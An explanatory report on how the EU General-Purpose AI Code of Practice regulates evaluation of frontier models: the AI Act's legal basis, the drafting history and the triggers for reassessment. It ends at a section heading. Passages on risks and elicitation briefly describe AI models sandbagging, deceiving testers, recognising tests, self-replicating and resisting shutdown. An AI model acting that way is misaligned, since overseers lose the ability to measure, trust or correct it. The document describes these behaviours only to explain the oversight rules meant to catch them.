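# Model evaluation requirements in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

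## The AI Act's duty to evaluate and the legal role of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the press release with which the European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets out each of these developers' duties in a few lines. The Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain what a company can do to meet them. The Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only the most capable models, contains the requirements on model evaluation, which means testing a model to learn what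 it can do, how it tends to behave and what harm could follow.

### One sentence of law

Article 55(1)(a) of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop models and place them on the EU market, to evaluate their general-purpose models with systemic risk "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It also requires them to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

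Besides evaluation, Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) called the Act "relatively vague" on how to carry out these duties. That criticism is fair for evaluation, because Article 55 does not specify which tests a provider should run, how hard the testers should try or who they should be. Recital 114, part of the preamble and not binding by itself, adds a little detail. It calls for evaluation above all before a model is first placed on the market, and allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Act therefore lets a provider test its own model without outside testers.

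Providers of less capable models have a lighter duty. Under Article 53, a provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that includes the testing process and evaluation results, and must give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses systemic risk. The obligation to carry out evaluations to a given standard begins only with Article 55.

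Article 55 applies to providers of models that Article 51 classes as posing systemic risk. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this is hard to establish from outside, lawmakers added a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). CSET gives 10^23 operations as the threshold for a general-purpose model, and lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above 10^25.

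Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and the Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, and it can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A model stays in the class even if it is released under an open-source licence. It also stays in the class if its provider offers it only inside the provider's own products, because offering others an AI system that contains the model counts as placing the model on the market, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

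### A code in place of standards

In EU product law, lawmakers usually write broad requirements, and the European standardisation organisations turn them into technical specifications. A specification becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission has requested it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

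The AI Act refers to "standardised protocols", but no harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models existed when the duties were about to apply. Article 56 fills the gap with codes of practice, which can describe acceptable testing in the meantime. The AI Office encourages and helps outside parties to draw up these codes at EU level. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) reports that the Code went through three drafts and missed its expected date of May 2025. The final version appeared 23 days before providers' duties began.

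### What adherence proves

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes the Code in its first objective as a guide for demonstrating compliance with the Act, but recognises that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET gives adherence more weight, saying that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", so EU regulators will assume that a company adhering to the Code complies with the Act.

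The drafters' caveat does not by itself refute CSET, because a presumption of conformity is rebuttable and a document could create one without being conclusive evidence. But the wording of the Act shows that CSET's reading is legally wrong. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, paragraph 4, providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence grants the presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with European harmonised standards. Article 55(2) does the same for the systemic-risk duties, including evaluation.

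The difference would matter in a dispute where a signatory (a provider that has signed the Code or one of its chapters) had run every test the chapter asks for but missed a dangerous capability that a competent tester would have found. Under a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to rebut a presumption that the signatory had complied. Under the Code, adherence is one piece of evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it, since no provision sets this.

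CSET's account is still roughly right about why a company would sign the Code. Under a third sentence in Article 53(4), providers that neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A company that adheres to the Code avoids this, which is a real legal advantage, though a smaller one than a presumption. The European Commission similarly promotes signing as a way to get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods of proof would give.

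The Code creates no legally binding obligations, as Paul, Weiss note, and a company that refuses to sign it breaks no law. The company is still subject to Article 55, however, and has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. CSET expects the Code to signal how much depth and rigour the Commission will look for in that case, which would give the evaluation clauses some influence over companies that never accepted them.

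In July 2025 CSET expected the Commission to adopt the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law. In 2026 the EU changed how it assesses codes by replacing Article 56(6) of the AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the new paragraph, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and publishes its view of the code's adequacy. The paragraph doesn't mention an implementing act. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code without defining approval, so the published assessment is now the closest thing to an official decision on a code.

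### Inside the Safety and Security chapter

The chapter consists of ten commitments, divided into more detailed measures, followed by a glossary and four appendices. Commitment 1 concerns the Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), a standing document in which each signatory describes how it manages systemic risk across its models. Commitments 2, 3 and 4 cover identifying a particular model's systemic risks, analysing them, and deciding whether they are acceptable. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as filtering the model's outputs, and Commitment 6 covers security against theft or leaks. Under the remaining four, a signatory reports to the AI Office on each model in a Model Report (7), assigns responsibility for risk within the company (8), reports serious incidents (9), and keeps records and, where necessary, publishes summaries (10).

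A signatory applies these commitments through a four-step process, which it must complete at least once before placing a model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and then determines whether they are acceptable, using criteria it has set in its Framework. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from identification. It may proceed only when it has found the risks acceptable.

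Evaluation belongs to the second step, where Samwald and colleagues list it as one of five elements of risk analysis. For cyber offence, for example, the signatory gathers information that does not depend on its own model, from sources such as incident databases, expert interviews or forecasts of hardware trends. It evaluates the model, perhaps by having it search real software for vulnerabilities, and models the risk by tracing how an attacker could use the model to cause damage. It estimates the probability and severity of that harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and monitors the model after release for signs that the estimate was wrong. The elements may overlap and repeat, and the model-independent information must inform the design of the evaluations. A benchmark score alone is an incomplete analysis, because the signatory must also connect it to a way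 the model could cause harm.

The evaluation clause proper is Measure 3.2. Signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) and effects. They must include open-ended testing, meant to turn up behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Where the Act names a single method, adversarial testing, Measure 3.2 gives eight kinds as examples. Three of them recur in every discussion of the chapter:

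- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which allows comparison between models.
- In red-teaming, people or automated tools attack the model in search of inputs that bring out harmful behaviour.
- A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it.

The list also includes model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a dangerous trait so they can study it, and proxy evaluations, which replace tests that would require classified material. These are examples, so a signatory can choose among them or use another method, provided that it suits the model and the risk. Measure 3.2 does not use the word "standardised", which appears in Article 55.

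### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code fixes four systemic risks in advance. The first is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, in particular by lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they can do. The second is cyber offence, where a model in the same ways enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks on targets such as critical infrastructure. The third is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception and self-replication. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

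These four risks are a minimum. Each signatory must also list other candidates under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and decide which are systemic for its model. The drafters' examples include major accidents, threats to privacy, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on the model. Signatories make the initial judgement themselves, but the fixed list prevents them from deciding that, say, loss of control is not a risk worth testing for.

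### Three grades of quality

How much the chapter requires depends largely on three similar terms that the glossary defines separately. "Best practice" is whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. "State of the art" is the forefront of research, governance and technology, which by definition goes beyond best practice. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, whether it draws on best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

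Best practice depends on the industry's own opinion, so a company could meet it by doing what its competitors do. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so matching competitors is not enough if researchers have published a better method. Signatories have more room where the standard is only "appropriate", as with the number and detail of their risk scenarios. However, they recognise in the chapter's recitals that appropriate measures will often have to be state-of-the-art ones, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Both standards change as the field advances, and neither the Act nor the glossary names a body that decides what the current state of the art is. Signatories must record why they chose a particular method, so that the AI Office can ask for the reasons.

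### The timetable

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied to providers since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, such as requesting information and access to models, took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists all these dates. Articles 111(3) and 113(b) of the Act are the legal basis for each date except the start of enforcement.

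The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement was due to begin, did not change the wording or dates of the evaluation duty. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as AI in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also amends Articles 111 and 113, but leaves the two provisions on general-purpose models unchanged, and it does not amend Articles 51, 53 or 55. Every model on CSET's list of examples was already on the market when CSET compiled it in July 2025, so those models have until August 2027 to comply, while any new model above the threshold has had to comply from the day of its release.

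## Where the evaluation clauses came from

The drafters of the Safety and Security chapter published their first version in November 2024 and the final text eight months later. They had little time to invent a testing regime, and much of what they asked for already existed. Two research papers from 2023 had set out the main kinds of test and who should run them, and by the time drafting began, several AI companies had written policies that tied test results to safeguards. The drafters turned this earlier work into commitments that a regulator could check. They also tried setting numerical targets for how thorough the testing should be, but abandoned them.

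### Two papers from 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) argued that developers needed to test for extreme risks, such as harm that kills tens of thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existing evaluations measured things like bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and very few tested for harm on this scale. The paper proposed two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause extreme harm, for instance by finding and exploiting flaws in software. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model has a propensity to cause it, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that its developer never gave it.

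Measure 3.2 of the chapter keeps this pair as "capabilities" and "propensities". The paper's list of nine dangerous capabilities also overlaps heavily with the Code's four fixed risks. Cyber-offence appears in both. Weapons acquisition corresponds to the CBRN risk, and persuasion and manipulation to harmful manipulation. Deception, situational awareness (a model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape its environment and run copies of itself elsewhere) could all lead to the fourth risk, loss of control. The Code has no separate fixed risk for political strategy, long-horizon planning or the ability to build new AI systems.

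"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicted that alignment evaluations would be harder to build than capability evaluations. A chatbot's statement that it would accept being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. The paper therefore suggested a cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals have gone wrong. By this reasoning, propensity tests give weaker assurance than capability tests, though the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies the same state-of-the-art standard to both.

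The chapter's requirement on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capabilities, also has a forerunner here. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance, so earlier tests would have underrated it. They recommended that evaluators look for hidden abilities through prompt engineering (careful wording of instructions) or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They also thought the field would eventually need tests that could rule out a model deliberately appearing safe in order to pass.

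Their plan called for testing throughout a model's life. Before a large training run, developers would test earlier or smaller models and forecast what the new one might do. They would test again at regular intervals during training, before release and after it, and would delay or pause training if the results were alarming enough. The plan treated testing by the developer's own staff as essential, because they know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. It also called for developers to let outside researchers explore the model and independent auditors judge whether it was safe to release. It urged governments to make external audits mandatory for highly capable models, but acknowledged that the supply of auditors was under-developed.

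The paper also recommended that developers share their risk assessments before release with auditors, outside researchers, regulators or the public, and report worrying results to regulators and to one another. The chapter's Model Report and its commitment on serious incidents now require similar reporting to the AI Office. The paper warned that if results were shared more widely, a rival that saw strong results might rush its own release, and a malicious actor could copy the techniques testers used to draw out dangerous abilities.

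Two months later, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered what governments should do about such models. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough. They proposed safety standards written with a wide range of stakeholders, reporting duties that would let regulators see what companies were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could mean penalties from a supervisory authority or, for the riskiest activities only, a licence that a company would need before training or releasing a model. The EU chose the first option, with the AI Office as supervisor, and does not require providers to hold a licence.

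Anderljung and colleagues recommended assessing a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. They also specified, as Shevlane and colleagues had not, that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. For example, a model that repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find adds little risk. The human uplift studies listed in Measure 3.2 measure how much difference access to the model makes.

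They said outside testers should be skilled at drawing out a model's abilities, have access close to what a real user would have, and get enough money, information and time to avoid a shallow audit that gives false assurance. The testers' results should go to the public or to a regulator, and they should be able to check updates quickly, before the updates take effect. After release, the developer should repeat a lightweight version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. The chapter's "lighter-touch" evaluations follow the same idea but have no fixed interval.

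The paper also acknowledged that evaluation methods were immature and still lacked qualities such as standardisation and objectivity. It warned that premature government action could lock in poor practice. More than a year later, the Code's drafters still had few agreed protocols to cite, although Article 55 requires standardised ones, so they had to describe good testing in general terms.

Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, two of the nine chairs and vice-chairs named on the chapter's title page, had signed the first paper, and Anderljung was also the first-listed author of the second. The evaluation clauses were in the risk assessment working group's section of the drafts. Matthias Samwald chaired that group, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Bengio instead chaired the group on technical mitigation, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on governance, whose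 section included the commitment on external assessment. The shared names show that the drafters knew this work, but they don't prove that anyone copied from it. The groups worked closely together, and by 2024 the ideas had spread well beyond the original authors.

Industry researchers also helped write these papers. Shevlane and several of his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere's research lab, although it notes that their participation did not commit their employers. So the basic programme of testing for dangerous capabilities, with outsiders involved, came partly from people at companies that the Act now regulates.

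### Company policies and the Seoul commitments

The companies soon wrote similar ideas into their own rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These were the first prominent developer safety frameworks, company policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Under each one, a company that finds a certain capability in a model must have certain protections in place before it goes further.

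Anthropic's policy covered harm of the same order as the 2023 papers. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that work through a computer's command line, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The AI model had to cause the harm directly, and the harm had to be one that would not have occurred without it. The death toll is lower than the one Shevlane and colleagues had used, and the last condition resembles the comparison Anderljung and colleagues had called for that summer.

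In May 2024 sixteen companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. They promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage those risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The pledge was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

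The Code's drafters explained its conditional form in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). If a model has "capability X", the signatory puts in place "Y risk mitigations", and "Z KPIs" (key performance indicators, or measurable signs of compliance) track whether it has done so. The final chapter kept the capabilities and mitigations but dropped the KPIs.

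The Code's systemic risk tiers developed from the capability thresholds in companies' own policies. OpenAI's first framework graded each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" for each field of concern. Under Measure 1.1 of the chapter, each signatory is to describe and justify its tiers and outline the safeguards it would need on reaching each one. Signatories set their own thresholds, as companies did in those policies.

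The Code's safety margin came from Anthropic's safety buffers. Anthropic had designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level of capability, because a model in training can improve between tests. The buffer has to be larger than the expected improvement, or a model could reach that level unnoticed. The second draft of the Code asked for a "considerable safety margin" because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, users may find ways to improve it after release, and the evidence is generally uncertain.

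The chapter's trigger points developed from the evaluation intervals in company policies. The first policies measured these intervals mainly in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains from better algorithms. Anthropic undertook to test after every fourfold increase and OpenAI after every twofold increase, while Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. The chapter sets no multiple, so signatories choose and justify their own trigger points. They may define these by time, training compute or development stage, or by changes in who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, or what its tools allow it to do. This approach is vaguer than a fixed multiple, but it can catch changes that don't affect training compute, such as giving a finished model new tools.

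One small clause came almost directly from the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to explain how, if at all, outside parties such as governments take part in their risk decisions. Measure 13.4 of the second draft cited those commitments by name and required signatories to disclose whether external actors had any input into decisions to develop or release a model. The drafters said they had clarified, in response to feedback, that outside input was not itself required. In the final chapter, the clause is a point in Measure 1.1, under which signatories describe whether such input influences their decisions and by what process.

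No company's policy had contained a standing duty to answer to a regulator with legal powers. A company could amend its policy whenever it chose and was the only judge of its own compliance. A signatory may still amend its Framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change. At least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, it must assess whether the Framework is still adequate and identify any instances in which it did not follow it. The Framework must also state when the signatory expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and the assumptions behind that estimate, which gives the AI Office advance warning.

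### How much of the Code companies had already written down

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the third draft of the Code with what companies had already published. For each measure under the sixteen safety and security commitments, they collected relevant passages from the public documents of over a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These documents included safety frameworks and model cards (summaries of a model's properties and test results that companies publish with the model).

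The researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures, and from fewer than five for the rest. This is fairly good evidence that the drafters mostly built the chapter on ideas already current in the industry. Measures that depend on the AI Office, such as sending it a Model Report, could have close parallels in company practice but no exact precedent before the Act.

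The result does not show that companies were already complying, and Stelling and colleagues did not present it as a test of legal compliance. A passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it. For example, a company may write that it uses external testers without using them for every model or giving them enough time. Five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, so a measure may have precedents even if most of the industry has never mentioned it. Public documents are an imperfect guide to behaviour, because companies may do less than they announce or keep some of their testing private.

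The mapping covers the March 2025 draft of the Code, which the drafters later revised. The Oxford institute that hosts the report dated it 11 July 2025, one day after the Commission published the final Code.

### From the first draft to performance indicators

The AI Office launched the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, according to IRIS Merlin's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and held a workshop for model providers on 23 October. The chairs and vice-chairs appointed by the AI Office finished the first draft in time for publication on 14 November. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) describes the draft as based on a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions.

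The European AI Office's survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), gave participants two weeks to respond. The AI Office asked them to rate each measure on a scale from removing it entirely to leaving it close to its current form, and to say which key performance indicator they would add. The answer boxes on transparency and copyright allowed 2,000 characters each, but those on risk identification and analysis allowed only 500. That left little room to propose a workable indicator for testing an AI model. The AI Office received 354 submissions.

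Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the draft called for "best-in-class" evaluation practices and continuous assessment. Respondents asked what such standards meant in practice. In the second draft, published on 19 December, the drafters wrote that most of their changes to the evaluation clauses answered requests to define key terms.

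The second draft contained the most specific version of the elicitation clause in any of the drafts. Measure 10.4 required signatories to test with a state-of-the-art level of elicitation, which meant matching both the best-known combination of techniques for that model or comparable ones and what a realistic malicious user could achieve. The techniques included fine-tuning, prompt engineering and giving the model tools, as well as switching off its safeguards or testing a version not trained to refuse requests. Signatories had to try to minimise the risk of sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. They also had to give evaluators enough computing power and staff to notice software bugs or refusals that would make a model look weaker than it was.

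The drafters then set numerical targets for elicitation, based on the engineering hours a company spent on its largest internal project outside safety. Elicitation hours should average 75% of that figure for the highest risk tiers and 33% for lower tiers. If the largest project took 40,000 engineering hours, the upper target would be 30,000 hours of elicitation work, far more than most safety testing involves. The draft did not specify whether the average applied to each evaluation or to all of them together, which would have made a large difference to the hours required.

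Other clauses also had targets. At the highest risk tier, 80% of the evaluations in a Model Report should be state of the art, and other parties or researchers should have reproduced half of them. Across all tiers, three-quarters of evaluations should show high validity, meaning the results were sound and could be applied outside the test, and companies should report the uncertainty of every evaluation. Larger companies should devote 10% of their research hours to exploratory safety work. The drafters called all the indicators preliminary and invited criticism.

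### Why the indicators disappeared

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, contained no key performance indicators (KPIs). The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and that stakeholders should not expect KPIs in the final Code. LexisNexis (2025) described the draft as a move from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations, which gave providers more room in how they met the Code's aims. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments against flexibility as the technology evolves.

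These explanations are brief, but the indicators had weaknesses when judged by the drafters' own principles. Both the second and third drafts call for measures that resist circumvention and avoid unnecessary proxy metrics. Engineering hours are a proxy, since a small team of experts can get more out of a model than a large team without the right skills. The comparison with the largest non-safety project would also have been easy to manipulate. A company could have cut its testing target by about two-thirds just by splitting that project into three equal ones.

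The percentages could also have given companies an excuse to fall short. Measure 10.2 of the second draft committed signatories to state-of-the-art evaluations, but its indicator set a target of only 80% for evaluations at the highest risk tier. A company that met the target could have argued that it had done enough, even if one in five of its most important tests was below standard. Measure 3.2 of the final chapter has no such percentage, so a company cannot cite one to defend weaker tests.

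Removing the figures made the regulator's job harder, however, because an official can check whether a company met a target of 75% far more easily than whether its elicitation was state of the art. The second draft also had a definition of state-of-the-art evaluations that would have helped the AI Office. It covered methods that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would accept as among the best indicators. It excluded saturated benchmarks, on which models already score near the maximum, and any method that the AI Office had listed as insufficiently rigorous. The definition in the final glossary includes neither the list nor the reference to what most researchers think.

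The elicitation requirement itself remained after the change. The third draft kept state-of-the-art evaluation as part of Commitment II.4, on risk analysis, and moved the details of all its commitments into separate documents. Under Appendix 3 of the chapter's final version, signatories are still expected to match the techniques of realistic malicious users and to guard against sandbagging, but the effort is not measured in hours.

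### External testing through the four drafts

The clause on outside testers changed more in substance. Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying a model with systemic risk. The testers could include the AI Office and suitable third parties, who might also review the signatory's own evidence. This was meant to assess risks more accurately and give people outside the company some assurance.

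The Decoder considered this a significant tightening of the Act, with good reason, since Recital 114 accepts internal testing. It also asked who would have the expertise to test the most complex models, whether the AI Office did, and how testers would keep what they learned about a company's technology confidential. The draft left the question of expertise open.

In the second draft the clause grew into Commitment 16, on external risk assessment, in the governance section. The evaluation commitment covered both internal and external evaluations, so both kinds of tester had to meet the same scientific standards. Under Measure 10.9, signatories would give evaluators enough time, model access, engineering support and computing power, conditions close to those Anderljung and colleagues had set in 2023. Signatories would also work towards giving more evaluators "grey- and white-box access", meaning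 partial or full access to a model's internal workings, as far as security allowed.

The third draft made the duty firmer and added an exception. Under Commitment II.11, signatories would obtain independent external assessments, including model evaluations, before placing a model on the market, unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". They would also help outside researchers explore the model after release. The text of the commitment no longer mentioned the AI Office as a possible tester. In the final chapter, the pre-release duty is in Appendix 3, which excuses a signatory if its model is similarly safe to one already accepted, or if it searches for qualified evaluators but finds none. The second exception addresses the shortage of testers that Shevlane and colleagues described in 2023 and The Decoder raised again in 2024.

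### From nineteen commitments to ten

The second draft had 19 commitments for models with systemic risk, the third had 16 and the final chapter has 10. Most of the reduction came from merging commitments. Between the second and third drafts, the drafters merged the risk taxonomy into risk identification, and merged evidence collection, including evaluation, into risk analysis. They also combined the commitment on development and deployment decisions with the one on judging whether a risk is acceptable.

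The reduction from 16 to 10 commitments followed the same pattern. Assessment across the model's lifecycle became Measure 1.2, and the commitment to check whether the Framework is adequate became part of Measure 1.3. Notifications to the AI Office went partly into Measure 1.4, and protection for workers who report risks joined the measure on risk culture. Documentation and public transparency became a single commitment. External assessment stopped being a commitment of its own and became a requirement on how signatories carry out evaluations.

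That last move affected evaluation the most. The third draft listed the duty to use outside testers among its commitments. The final text includes it only in an appendix on evaluation standards, which signatories need not follow for the lighter-touch evaluations they run at trigger points. The duty still binds signatories before release, but its scope is narrower. Commitment II.11 in the third draft covered external assessment of systemic risk as a whole, including evaluations, while the final text requires external evaluation of the model.

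It is less clear who pressed for these changes. The chairs attributed them to stakeholder feedback, including 336 submissions on the second draft, but did not say who had asked for what. The AI Office had promised to keep the responses to its first survey confidential. The explanatory notes in the second draft show that some respondents wanted more detail on safeguards and clearer definitions, but by March the chairs were emphasising simplification and a more streamlined structure.

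Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs from October 2024. In March 2025 the chairs planned further workshops for civil society organisations and downstream industry, the companies that build products on other firms' models. Providers had the clearest interest in avoiding a target based on their engineering hours, so it is plausible that they wanted the indicators removed. Their early access and their interest are not evidence that their objections were decisive, since respondents with no commercial stake could have pointed out the same flaws in the figures.

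In August 2025, the evaluation organisation METR updated a template for a company safety framework based on the Code's wording (METR, 2025). Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. The new template replaced a version based on the Code's third draft and includes sections on risk tiers, similarly safe models and standards for evaluation. METR released it into the public domain for any company to adapt, noting that it does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

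## When a model must be evaluated and when it is exempt

Measure 1.2 requires two levels of evaluation. Throughout a model's life, the signatory must run quick checks at times it chooses. Before placing the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, the signatory must complete the four-step assessment, using evaluations that meet the standards in Appendix 3 for rigour, staffing and outside testers. Measure 7.6 sets out when the signatory must repeat the full assessment. Under Appendix 2, the signatory may skip part of the work if the model is no riskier than one already accepted.

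### Trigger points and the full assessment

Under Measure 1.2, the quick checks at these trigger points are "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests. A company that trains a model over four months might run an automated set of hacking tasks at the end of each month, before its staff start using the model, and before it connects the model to the internet. The trigger points only have to be "appropriate", so the AI Office would have to challenge the company's reasons if it thought the tests were too infrequent.

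If the results are worrying, the signatory has to widen or deepen its testing, or go straight to a full assessment. The chapter does not specify how bad a result must be to require this, and the evidence may be weak, because lighter-touch tests need not meet the elicitation standards in Appendix 3. The signatory depends mostly on these tests and on what it learns from incidents until the model is released, when it also has monitoring data from users.

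The lower standard makes frequent testing practical. Appendix 3 gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a company that tested to the full standard at every trigger point could spend much of a training run on evaluations. Frequent, lighter tests can also reveal a sudden jump in ability months before a thorough test at the end would.

A company developing its first model with systemic risk may pass some stages without any trigger points, because training can be well advanced before it has to confirm its Framework. It must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release.

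A signatory must complete the full assessment by the day of release, but the Code sets no earliest date for it. In the chapter's glossary, "model" generally includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. Testing only a finished chatbot that refuses dangerous requests would therefore leave the assessment incomplete. A signatory can reuse parts of the model's earlier assessments if they are still appropriate.

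If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send its Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version explaining why it judged the risks acceptable. This extension does not apply to the assessment itself.

### What forces a repeat

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

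- A condition has arisen that the signatory had itself listed as one that would invalidate its reasoning.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or are about to, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
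- New evidence has cast serious doubt on the earlier evaluations, or researchers have developed much better methods.

Because of the words "or a similar one", an accident involving a rival's model could oblige a signatory to reassess its own. Samwald and colleagues define a similar model as one with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, judged on the information available to the signatory.

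If a signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version on the market. If something else prompts the assessment, it has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it learns of the problem, which the chapter does not specify in days. Once it has confirmed the updated report, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

A signatory must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified systemic risk.

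The exception for unchanged models is narrow. If a company gives a model a new tool, it changes the model's affordances, so the six-month duty continues even if the model itself stays the same. A better test published elsewhere can also be grounds for a repeat evaluation, even if nothing about the model has changed. Limiting the duty to the most capable models matters more in practice, because an older model can keep millions of users after its provider releases a stronger one, yet no longer need a scheduled update.

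The exception for an imminent replacement depends on a forecast of when the new model will be released. The measure does not specify what happens if the company skips the update for the old model and then postpones the release. Since the exception applies only when the release is less than a month away, a long delay would presumably restore the duty to update.

### Similarly safe or safer models

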